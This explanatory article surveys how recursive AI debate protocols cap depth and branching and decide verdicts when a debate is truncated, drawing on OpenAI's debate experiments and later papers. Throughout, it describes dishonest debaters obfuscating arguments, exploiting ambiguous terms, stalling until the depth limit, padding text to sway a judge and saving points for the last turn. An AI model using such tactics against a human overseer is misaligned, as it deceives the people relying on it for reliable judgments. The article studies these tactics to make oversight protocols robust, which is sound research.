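# Depth limits and truncation rules in recursive AI debate

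## What is a recursive debate, and why does it need a stopping point?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check on their own. Two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the system that convinces the judge earns the reward. In a recursive debate, the debaters pick one disputed part of the argument, then one disputed part of that, and continue until the remaining question is small enough for the judge to settle. Because the judge's time and computing time are both limited, the rules also have to set how many times the debaters may narrow the question, and what happens to the verdict if the debate stops before the judge can settle it.

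### The basic game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the simplest form of the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum (one agent gains what the other loses), so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. The agents debate during training, and afterwards the system can answer questions without a debate.

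The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. In their example of choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the second statement would pick Bali without considering the passport, and one who stopped after the third would pick Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

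This debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. Nobody compares the beaches or the February weather, and an agent who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses.

### Narrowing the dispute

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested the debate game with human debaters, who argued about physics puzzles before non-expert judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that free-form debate worked badly. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still did not reach reliable verdicts.

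To remedy this, the team made the narrowing explicit. Each debater backs a claim with several smaller statements, called subclaims. The opponent objects to some of them. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the process repeats. The judge rules only on the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

It makes sense to decide the whole debate on one small dispute because, if a claim follows from its subclaims, it can only be false if at least one of them is false. An honest debater who can spot the false subclaim at each level can trace the error down to a statement small enough to make it obvious. The dishonest debater cannot defend the original claim by pointing to the many other subclaims that were true. If the claim does not follow from its subclaims, the honest debater can object to that step instead.

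The write-up illustrates the procedure with a count of prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater says there are nine, and the honest debater objects. To defend nine, the dishonest debater needs smaller counts that add up to nine, and one of them is a count of five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and the debate moves to that dispute. The dishonest debater defends the count of five partly by claiming that two primes lie between 5 and 10, where the honest debater says there is one. The judge can look at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and see that only 7 is prime, which defeats both this claim and the claim of nine primes up to 20 that depends on it.

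The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous, and the example includes an attempt to exploit that. If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes. The honest debater therefore asks a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate what the range means, a device that Barnes and colleagues call cross-examination. The copy answers that it means numbers above 5 and up to 10, which makes the count of two false. If the range had included 5, that number would have fallen into two ranges and the smaller counts would no longer have added up properly, so the honest debater could still have exposed the error by attacking the addition. This debate ended because no objections remained, before it reached its length limit.

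### The argument as a tree, the debate as a path

A small drawing can show the whole dishonest argument. The disputed counts come from the write-up, and the other two can be calculated, assuming the debater splits each range in two.

```
9 primes up to 20 (really 8)
├── 5 primes up to 10 (really 4)         <- disputed
│   ├── 3 primes up to 5 (really 3)
│   └── 2 primes from 6 to 10 (really 1) <- disputed; the judge checks this
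└── 4 primes from 11 to 20 (really 4)
```

The top claim is the root of the tree, and each claim's subclaims are directly below it. The debate follows one path from the root through the two disputed counts to the bottom. It skips the primes from 11 to 20 and the primes up to 5 because the debaters don't dispute those counts.

A level is one step down from a claim to one of its subclaims. The depth of a debate is the number of these steps, which is two in the drawing. The depth limit, written *d*, is the largest number of levels the rules allow. Branching, written *q*, is the number of subclaims a debater may offer under each claim, which is also two in the drawing. A checkable claim is one the judge can settle reliably without further argument, such as a claim about how many primes there are from 6 to 10.

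*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same picture mathematically. A debater splits a claim into *q* subclaims, the opponent may select one, and the process repeats to depth *d*, where a human judges the last subclaim directly. Exploring the full tree would take time proportional to *q*^*d*. In one of the paper's examples, a claim rests on 99 published papers. If each paper's own claims rested on 99 further pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, the bottom of the tree would hold 970,299 items, but a single path to it would have only three steps.

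This saving is the main attraction of recursive debate, but it depends on the opponent's ability to find flaws. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes describes one debater as holding a tree in their head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent searches for a flaw and ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the parts of the tree that nobody examined. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose error neither side can locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. In that case, a sound leaf is very weak evidence that the rest of the tree is sound.

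Barnes also distinguishes two trees that are easy to confuse. The argument tree contains the claims that support the top claim. The game tree contains every reply a debater could make at every point, including bad ones. The original 2018 proposal describes a debate as a path through all possible debates, which make up the game tree. Depth and branching, as defined above, refer to the argument tree.

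What counts as checkable depends on the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that a different version is installed. A judge who could never review the whole change can quickly look up the installed version. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory deciding whether one statement about functors follows from three others that both debaters accept. The logic is easy to follow without understanding the terms, though the researchers acknowledge that readers may find the example unsettling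 and that only experiments can show whether people do this well.

A debate can also trade depth for branching, so a depth limit means little unless the rules fix the branching too. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a circuit of simple logic gates that turns a string of input bits into a yes or a no. In one debate, the two sides walk down from the output, choosing one of two wires at each gate, until they reach a single input bit that the judge can look up. The judge reads at most one bit for each level of the circuit, plus the input bit. In another debate, the first side writes down the value of every gate, the second points to one gate whose value is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. This debate has a single level, with as many branches as the circuit has gates. For a circuit of a million gates arranged a thousand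 levels deep, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits in the first debate and about 23 in the second, but the second requires one side to write out a million values.

### Levels are not turns

A turn is one speech by one debater. A debate can have many turns but no levels, as in most experiments on debate with language models.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems in three formats, labelled A, AB and ABA. In A, Alice presents a solution and the judge rules on it. AB adds a critique from Bob, and ABA also gives Alice a rebuttal. The added turns don't change the judge's question, which is whether Alice's final answer is correct. Bob may attack a single line of the solution, but no rule turns that line into the new topic or makes the verdict depend on it.

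Other work also varies the number of turns. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters argue for three rounds under a word limit before the judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with debates that have only opening statements. *Verdict* (2025), which describes a software library for building AI judges, gives three to five rounds as the usual length before the judge reviews the whole transcript.

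In these experiments, a "round" usually means another exchange of speeches on the same question. In the OpenAI write-up, it means a complete cycle of arguments and objections about one claim, and each new round goes down a level, so one level can take several turns. Results on extra speeches, whether positive or negative, therefore don't show whether extra levels of narrowing would help.

### Why the narrowing has to stop

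The judge's time is the first constraint. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Narrowing helps because the final dispute is small, but the judge may still need the earlier rounds to understand the final claim. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. The person might be able to check each step but lose track of the whole.

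One transcript proves little, because the losing side may have argued badly, so training relies on rewarding good play over a great many debates. Each extra level of recursion adds text for both debaters to produce in every one of those debates, and it can also add to the work needed to produce that text. In a debate over the number of primes up to some very large number, for example, Alice must supply a correct count for a new, smaller range each time the dispute narrows. The 2018 proposal suggests training a model to imitate the human judge, so that people need to rule on only a fraction of the debates, but the debaters still have to produce every argument.

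Some arguments would never end without a limit. A dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question so that the dispute never reaches anything the judge understands. A losing debater can also postpone defeat without repeating anything. In Go, for example, professional games rarely pass 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial games of more than 10^47. To detect debates that are making no progress, they propose asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement is still switching the judge to the other side at the end, the debate has not converged.

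However, a limit can easily be too tight. Irving and colleagues point out that even a simple statistic, such as the average of a large set of numbers, needs a certain depth because the debaters must keep dividing the set until they reach a single entry. With two branches at each level, a set of a million entries takes about 20 levels. With a hundred branches it takes three, but the debaters must produce and compare a hundred subclaims each time. If the limit is lower than the required depth, even an honest and capable debater cannot reduce the dispute to one entry.

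Suppose two debaters disagree by one about the number of primes up to roughly a million, and the rules allow ten levels with two branches each. After ten halvings, they still disagree by one about a range of roughly a thousand numbers, and a judge with ten minutes cannot count the primes in it. This is called truncation, when a debate reaches its limit before the judge can check the remaining dispute. The debate then needs a verdict rule, which turns its final state into a winner, a score or no answer. A rule that accepts unrefuted claims lets a liar win by keeping the error out of the judge's reach for ten levels, while a rule that rejects unproven claims makes an honest debater lose to anyone who keeps objecting. Designers therefore have to decide where to set the limit for a given question and judge, and who wins if the limit comes too soon.

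## How do existing formats cap depth and branching?

The most detailed rules for a recursive debate between people date from late 2019, when the OpenAI team set limits on claims, characters and levels. Most later experiments with language models limit only the number of speeches. A few narrow the dispute, but usually by no more than two or three levels.

### What free-text debate lacked

Barnes and colleagues at first limited only length. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, and better judges did not solve the problem, so the team chose a target it could measure more quickly, which was 90% correct verdicts in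 ten minutes. Honest debaters would need a clear advantage to reach this target, whereas a slight statistical edge would have been enough to beat the baselines.

A length limit does not make a debater answer a question. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and then added a new question. This short reply looked reasonable but avoided taking a position. Judges also struggled to track which objections a debater had already answered.

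One debater could also control how everyone approached the question. A dishonest debater would often break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking that argument did worse than one who presented a case. The team therefore wanted both debaters to build an argument, attack the other's, and move at the same time.

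### The rules of late 2019

Each round starts with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. The round then proceeds as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument contains two to four claims. Together with the claim or objection they support, these must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then object to each other's arguments, again at the same time. They may raise as many objections as they like, but each debater has only 250 characters for all of them. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
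3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges an objection accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
5. If no challenged objection remains, or if the depth limit has reached zero, the debate goes to the judge, a step that the team calls arbitration. The judge reads every round but rules on the last one, with instructions on what to infer if the debaters conceded every objection.

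When a round starts with the limit at zero, the debaters still write arguments and objections, but they don't choose whether to concede or challenge.

Under these rules, a debater can no longer ignore an objection. The rules do not specify who picks the objection for the next round, so the team let the dishonest debater pick it, to be conservative.

Each debater can make at most four claims, so the two arguments offer up to ten targets to attack, counting eight claims and the structure of each argument. The debate continues to the next level on only one of these targets.

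The rules include a depth limit but don't give a number. The character limits suggest a rough ceiling. Each round adds at most 1,000 characters, made up of two arguments and two sets of objections. With a depth limit of three, a debate can have four rounds, or 4,000 characters, which is about 670 words. With a limit of ten, it can reach 11,000 characters, or about 1,800 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need between seven and eight of the ten minutes to read that once.

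Debaters can save space by numbering a piece of text and referring to it later, as in "(3) implies (4)". An August 2020 call for testers, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, described the debate rules as "somewhat complicated" and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months.

### Why short statements are a problem

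The new structure made it harder to dodge a question, but the short statements still let dishonest debaters evade by using ambiguous terms. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and water spills over the edge of the tub. But "the iceberg" can mean the ice and the air bubble together, or only the ice.

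If the ambiguous term means only the ice, the ice's displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater can switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacks. Explaining the switch takes up much of a 250-character limit, and Barnes and colleagues found that it didn't work reliably. The judge can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters can't be fully precise in 250 characters either.

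Extra levels can make this worse, because each one takes a small statement out of its context. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a very long computation whose memory is too large to describe in full to the judge. The dishonest debater gives a false final result and describes the memory at the start, halfway through and at the end, so at least one half must contain an error.

At the first level, the honest debater can find the faulty half. Only one halfway state follows from the start, and only one leads to the false result, so the two must differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks about that bit and attacks whichever half conflicts with the answer. After two or more levels, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch are also vague. Each could fit an enormous number of exact states, so the honest debater can no longer find the faulty half with a manageable number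 of questions. A higher depth limit therefore helps little if the judge can't tell exactly what the claims at the bottom mean.

### Cross-examination

The team's solution was cross-examination, which means questioning an earlier copy of the opponent. In the prime-number debate, this settled what "between 5 and 10" meant. The copy dates from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed words, so it has no access to the rest of the debate, and its answer can't depend on which meaning later turned out to be most convenient.

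Outside the main debate, a debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose one answer to show the judge. The chosen exchange replaces that debater's argument in the round. The question and the answer can each have up to 200 characters, so ten exchanges could run to 4,000 characters, but the judge reads at most 400 of them.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the evasion.

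The same method helps with the long computation. If copies from the start of the debate answer consistently about each bit of memory, the honest debater can treat their answers as a complete record and search it for the error. If the answers are inconsistent, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends what debaters with unlimited computing power can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, while NEXP includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

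This is harder with people, because human debaters can't be copied. One workaround is to return to the earlier round whenever an answer surprises the questioner, settle what the words mean, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Another workaround uses teams of two. The answering debater's teammate, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question, and the asking team wins if its own second member can tell which answer came from that teammate. The researchers had not tested this version.

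AI debaters can be copied, but in cross-examination a dishonest debater benefits if its copies can coordinate their answers while the opponent, itself a copy of the same model, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no stable set of strategies for training to settle on.

### What changed in 2020

By December 2020, the OpenAI team had replaced claims and objections with questions and answers. In each round, both debaters break the main question into several subquestions and answer them. They can also propose different answers to the opponent's subquestions, and one disputed subquestion becomes the next topic. The judge decides which answer is better, so they don't have to call every statement true or false. "The King of France is bald" is a standard example of a statement that can be hard to judge that way, because France has no king.

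Every argument now includes one extra question about whether the round's questions and answers, taken together, support one main answer over the other. A debater can move the debate to that question if the opponent's answers are each correct but together are misleading. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument, but the new format reserves a branch for them at every level.

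The revised rules also let debaters give probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge picks the debater who gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The new rules therefore score how accurate the probabilities are, and debaters are trained to maximize their expected score instead of their number of wins. A debate now ends once neither debater will give up a small part of their score to continue.

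### Formats that limit turns

Among the formats without levels, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses two turns. Both debaters speak simultaneously in each turn about a short story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) has three rounds, for opening arguments, counterarguments and closing arguments, after which the judge can pick a winner or declare a tie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model produces an answer before two rounds of simultaneous speeches.

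In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters may not concede, so they have to keep arguing for all three rounds even if they have nothing useful left to add. Under the OpenAI rules, by contrast, conceding every objection ends the debate early.

*Meta-Moderator* (2026) uses a moderator model that reads the debaters' responses and either stops the debate with a final answer or lets it continue. If the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the moderator receives a different prompt that only allows it to answer.

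Limits on text can also keep a debater from winning through length during training. When Kenton and colleagues ran their debates without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer text. The researchers then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that increased with the number of extra words. Alice's original solution had no word limit. This kept the game balanced but stopped Bob from explaining some criticisms clearly, even where a longer explanation could have helped the judge. Even the 50-word limit, roughly 300 characters, allows slightly more text than the OpenAI rules allow for an argument.

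A fixed number of turns also lets whoever speaks last save their best criticism until the opponent can no longer reply. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former high-school debater, draws on American policy debate for a solution. Policy debaters must introduce their arguments in the first four speeches, which last eight or nine minutes each. The last four speeches are shorter and may only develop those arguments. The order of speakers also changes halfway, so the side defending the proposition speaks both first and last.

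Strict time limits in policy debate also lead many debaters to speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. According to the post, AI debaters with a fixed budget might switch to equally compressed, inhuman language. That would defeat the purpose of a limit meant to help a human judge.

### Formats that limit levels

Theoretical work usually treats depth and branching as variables. For a computation of *T* steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a natural breakdown with two branches and a depth of log *T*, so the depth grows by one level each time the number of steps doubles.

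Li and colleagues add a limit on how sensitive the breakdown may be to mistakes. In their example of 99 published papers, a claim is true if most of the papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has a good chance of finding one by checking a few at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single mistake could overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. Bob can object that this breakdown is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses. A cap on branching alone would not distinguish the two arguments, because both have 99 branches.

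The closest practical counterpart is in *When Debate Fails*, where Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to debate answers to questions about long passages. One model breaks the answer into subclaims, another estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the first chooses which one to break down next. The debate ends at a simple claim or at the maximum depth. A stronger model then checks the final claim several times and takes a majority vote.

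Guan and Hou limited the depth and the number of subclaims to save tokens and time. They don't give the exact limits, but the debate they print reaches its final claim at the second level, and that claim has little to do with the one before it. The restrictions are understandable, since 120 rounds of training took four days for their largest model, which has eight billion parameters. But the researchers acknowledge that these limits ruled out the deep trees and long chains of reasoning in which obfuscated arguments would normally arise.

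Other systems build a tree of debates and explore every branch. In *Tree-of-Debate* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), two models argue for the contributions of two research papers. Each topic can split into three subtopics, down to a maximum of three levels. A moderator opens another level if the arguments have developed, an important question remains open, or neither paper has clearly won. Any one of these reasons is enough, so the debate tends to continue. If the main topic doesn't count as a level, a full tree contains 39 smaller debates (3 + 9 + 27), compared with three on a single path. The debate has no winner because its aim is to write a comparison of the papers.

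*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a similar system that looks for weaknesses that a paper's authors haven't mentioned. Five critics with different specialties each start a tree with one criticism. If that criticism survives a reply from a model defending the paper, the moderator can add up to two more specific criticisms below it. The moderator needs at least two of three reasons to add them: there is a deeper issue, the evidence supports a narrower criticism, or the narrower criticism would add something new. The tree stops one level below the first criticism, because a second level found only slightly more of the known weaknesses and made the output much less precise. The five trees can therefore contain at most 15 criticisms in total.

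The table compares these limits. Formats without any narrowing have a depth of zero, and a dash marks an unspecified limit.

| Format | Unit capped | Depth | Branching | Text limit | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues, late 2019 | Levels | Limit required, no standard number | 2–4 claims per argument | 250 characters per argument; 250 for objections; 200 each for a cross-examination question and answer | Limit at zero, or no challenged objections |
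| OpenAI's revised rules, 2020 | Levels | — | Several subquestions, plus one about the whole argument | — | Neither debater pays to continue |
| Li and colleagues | Levels | *d* | *q*, if the breakdown is not too sensitive | — | Depth *d*, or a successful objection to the breakdown |
| Guan and Hou | Levels | Restricted; 2 in the printed debate | Restricted | — | Simple claim or maximum depth |
| Kargupta and colleagues | Levels | 3 | 3 subtopics | — | Moderator sees no reason to continue, or maximum depth |
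| *Tree-of-Concerns* | Levels | 1 | Up to 2 in each of 5 trees | — | Criticism fails, moderator declines to expand, or maximum depth |
| Kenton and colleagues | Turns | 0 | None | 50, 100 or 150 words per critique or rebuttal | One, two or three turns |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Turns | 0 | None | — | One answer and two rounds of speeches |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Turns | 0 | None | Word limit per speech | Three rounds |
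| *Arbiters of Ambivalence* | Turns | 0 | None | — | Three rounds |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Turns | 0 | None | — | Two simultaneous turns |
| *Meta-Moderator* | Turns | 0 | None | — | Moderator stops the debate, or maximum number of rounds |

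## Who wins when the limit is reached before a checkable claim?

When a debate reaches its limit before a claim the judge can check, the rules still have to produce a result. There are five main ways to do this. The judge can make a best guess about the last dispute. The rules can accept the last claim because nobody has refuted it, or reject it because nobody has proved it. The judge can also score the debaters by probability instead of naming a winner, or decline to answer. The choice affects the whole debate, because debaters who know the rule can plan for it from the start.

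### A sum of 1,024 numbers

Suppose a judge can add only two numbers, and two debaters disagree about the total of a list of 1,024 digits, each from 0 to 9. One debater, the proposer, states a total, splits the list in half and gives a sum for each half. The judge can check that the two sums add up to the total. The other debater, the objector, disputes one of the halves, and the proposer splits that half in the same way. After nine halvings, only two digits would remain, and the judge could add them. But the rules allow only six halvings, which leaves 16 digits, too many for the judge to add.

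The true total is 4,600. A dishonest proposer claims 4,664, which is 64 too high, and spreads the error evenly. Each half is then 32 too high, each quarter is 16 too high, and after six halvings each group of 16 digits is one too high. When the debate ends, the proposer is claiming that 16 digits add up to 71, and the honest objector is claiming they add up to 70.

The liar can also be the objector. An honest proposer claims 4,600 and gives correct sums throughout, but the objector disputes them, and the debate ends with the proposer saying 70 and the objector saying 71. Whichever debater is lying, the judge sees two numbers that differ by one and can't tell which is right. With three more halvings, the honest debater would win both debates.

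The table shows the result under each rule, assuming the judge has no other way to tell 70 from 71.

| Verdict rule | Dishonest proposer | Dishonest objector | What debaters do earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's best guess | Each side wins about half the time | Each side wins about half the time | Liars keep their errors small and play for the limit |
| An unrefuted claim stands | The liar wins | The honest proposer wins | Proposers can claim any plausible total |
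| An unsupported claim falls | The honest objector wins | The liar wins | Objectors dispute everything, and proposers avoid long sums |
| Probability score | Both score about zero | Both score about zero | Debaters move towards the answer the judge expects |
| No answer | Nobody wins | Nobody wins | Depends on how the rules score an unresolved debate |

### Guesses and burdens of proof

The best-guess rule is closest to the original 2018 proposal, in which Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner should be the agent who "said the most useful true thing". In their prime-counting example, the debaters keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, so the judge doesn't have to guess. If the debate stops with 16 digits left, the judge can't tell which debater said the true thing, and the verdict is close to random.

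A coin toss helps the liar, who would have lost after nine halvings. It also gives the liar a reason to prepare for the limit from the first move. If the liar put the whole error of 64 into one group of 16 digits, the claimed sum for that group would be 134, and the judge might notice that this requires an average of more than eight per digit. If the liar spread the error evenly over all 64 groups, each sum would be off by only one, and the judge would not notice. Even if the judge can spot an error of more than ten in a group, the liar can still add ten to each group, or 640 to the total. A guess therefore protects against large lies only to the extent that the judge can estimate a sum without working it out.

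If unrefuted claims stand, the proposer always wins this debate. The rule is good for completeness because an honest proposer is safe, but bad for soundness because a proposer who claims 4,664 wins just as one who claims 4,600 does. Barnes and colleagues made this assumption in 2019, with the judge treating an argument as correct if the other debater couldn't show a flaw in it. They recognized that a dishonest debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument.

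If unsupported claims are rejected, the objector always wins. This rule blocks all false totals, but it also blocks all true ones, because a dishonest objector can keep disputing correct sums until the limit. A proposer who knows this will avoid the question or answer a smaller one. For example, six halvings are enough for a list of 128 digits, because they reduce it to a pair. Prover-estimator debate also puts the burden on the side making the argument, since the prover loses if neither side can locate a flaw. Blockchain dispute games use a clock instead, and a side that runs out of time loses.

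Both of these rules need one debater to be the proposer, but in the 2019 OpenAI format both debaters build an argument. If one defends 4,600 and the other defends 4,664, neither total is refuted within six halvings, so each rule either accepts both claims or rejects both, and the judge still has to guess.

### Scoring the debaters by probability

In the simplest scoring rule, the judge gives each answer a probability, and each debater's score is the probability of their own answer minus the probability of the opponent's. If the judge considers 70 and 71 equally likely, both debaters score zero, which is also the average result of a coin toss in which the winner gains one point and the loser loses one. At even odds, a liar therefore has as much reason to try to reach the limit as under the best-guess rule.

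If the judge leans slightly to one side, such as 60% to 40%, a best guess gives the favored debater a full win, while the score gives that debater only 0.2 points. Under the score, debaters gain less from shifting the judge slightly in their favor, whether with good evidence or confident writing.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyze a scoring rule for questions with numerical answers. In their simplest model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of numbers, and the answer to the question depends on them. Both debaters can see the whole list. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing one number each. The judge can check any one number, so debaters gain nothing by lying about them. The judge updates perfectly on the revealed numbers but can consider only 2*N* of them.

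The debate then stops, and the judge calculates the average answer that is still to be expected, given the numbers revealed so far. Each debater loses points for being far from this estimate and gains points if the opponent is far from it:

score of debater 1 = |estimate − answer 2| − |estimate − answer 1|

This judge is a much better statistician than one who can add only two numbers, but the rule can be applied to the same list. If all ten digits are equally likely, the judge expects an average of 4.5 per digit, or a total of 4,608. The honest answer of 4,600 is 8 away from that total, and the false answer of 4,664 is 56 away. The honest debater would score 48 points before either side had revealed anything.

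However, a debater who answers 4,608 beats the honest debater by eight points. The honest debater can reveal a 0, which lowers the estimate by 4.5 and puts 4,600 slightly ahead. The opponent can then reveal a 9, which raises the estimate back to 4,608. Both digits are in the list. As long as neither side runs out of 0s and 9s, the estimate ends where it started, and the wrong answer wins. Kovařík and Carey argue that even this simple game reproduces the incentives in real debates to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing.

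### Christiano's rule by remaining depth

In a 2020 online discussion, Christiano described a way of judging that depends on how many levels the debate has left:

- With no levels left, the judge makes a best guess after reading what the debaters wrote.
- With *N* + 1 levels left and no challenges, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended each of their statements in a debate with *N* levels, and gives the best answer on that basis.
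- If a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement with one level fewer. The judge rules only on the new dispute and ignores the original one.

This follows by backward induction, which starts at the end of the debate and works back. With no levels left, the judge can check a sum of two digits by adding them. With one level left, a proposer can claim a sum for four digits and support it with sums for two pairs. If one of those sums were false, the objector would challenge it, and the judge would add that pair and find the mistake. A proposer who expects this won't give a false sum. If the objector stays silent, the judge can therefore accept the sum of four digits without checking either pair.

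The same argument then works for eight digits with two levels left, because the judge already has a reason to trust unchallenged sums of four digits. Each extra level doubles the number of digits the argument covers.

| Levels left | Longest sum the judge can accept if nobody challenges it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 digits |
| 1 | 4 digits |
| 2 | 8 digits |
| 3 | 16 digits |
| 6 | 128 digits |
| 9 | 1,024 digits |

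This only works if the debaters are good at the game. Early in training, an objector may stay silent because it hasn't noticed the error, and Christiano accepts that the judge's assumption is false at that stage. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a debate with *N* levels. If two answers could both survive such a debate, what a judge can infer from them is, in his words, "basically the open research question".

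With six levels, the chain of reasoning stops well short of 1,024 digits, so a proposer could defend either 4,600 or 4,664 all the way to the limit. In Christiano's view, the judge should largely ignore statements when conflicting positions are equally defensible at the available depth. If the debaters still disagree when no levels remain, the judge can infer nothing from the lack of a winner.

This changes what a debater should say at the start. An exact total is worth little because six levels can't support it, but the sum of the first 128 digits could help the judge and would survive a challenge. Christiano reported a similar pattern in the OpenAI experiments. If one debater's arguments were simple enough to settle within the available depth, and the opposite of the other debater's claims would have sounded just as reasonable, the more helpful debater usually won.

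### Demski's objections

Christiano was replying to Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, who doubted that debaters had any reason to break their claims down. Demski imagined a debater who says that a list adds up to 92 and gives no support. The opponent says 91, and gives 50 and 41 as the sums of the two halves. The first debater calls this a lie but doesn't say which half is wrong.

The judge can't add the whole list, so they have to decide whom to trust. The debater who said 92 answered first and was free to choose the correct total, so the judge may assume they did. Breaking down the sum gave the opponent two more statements to defend and no advantage.

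Christiano answered that a debater who justifies an answer should beat one who neither justifies their own answer nor challenges the other's. A false justification might succeed at first, but opponents would eventually learn to challenge it. Demski still found it unclear what happens after a challenge, and Christiano pointed to the 2019 rules, under which the judge decides the whole debate based on the new dispute. Demski also suggested hiding from the judge which debater answered first.

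Demski was also concerned that catching a debater in a lie doesn't prove that the opponent's answer is right. Both may be lying, or the lie may be about something unimportant. Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by telling judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under that assumption, a debater caught lying loses, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on.

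The assumption may be false in a particular debate, but Barnes and colleagues argue that debaters should still be honest if honest debaters beat every kind of dishonest debater more than half the time. A false assumption could still cause problems during training. If the judge reliably prefers complete honesty to dishonesty but doesn't reward being somewhat less dishonest, two dishonest models may have no way to become honest gradually.

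#### The last word

Demski also considered a rule from school debating. A statement counts as correct if nobody answers it and as wrong if somebody refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation in turn. This rewards whoever speaks last. If the debaters know when the debate will end, they can make an indefensible claim in the final turn. One turn earlier, they can make a claim that would take more than one turn to refute. The same reasoning extends back to the first turn, so backward induction favors dishonesty.

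Critic models in a recent self-play training project learned to save their best point for the last turn, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. One commenter on the post suggests requiring debaters to raise each argument at the first opportunity, unless it responds to something new, and training the judge to enforce this. In a debate that narrows, the equivalent rule would allow only arguments about the current subclaim.

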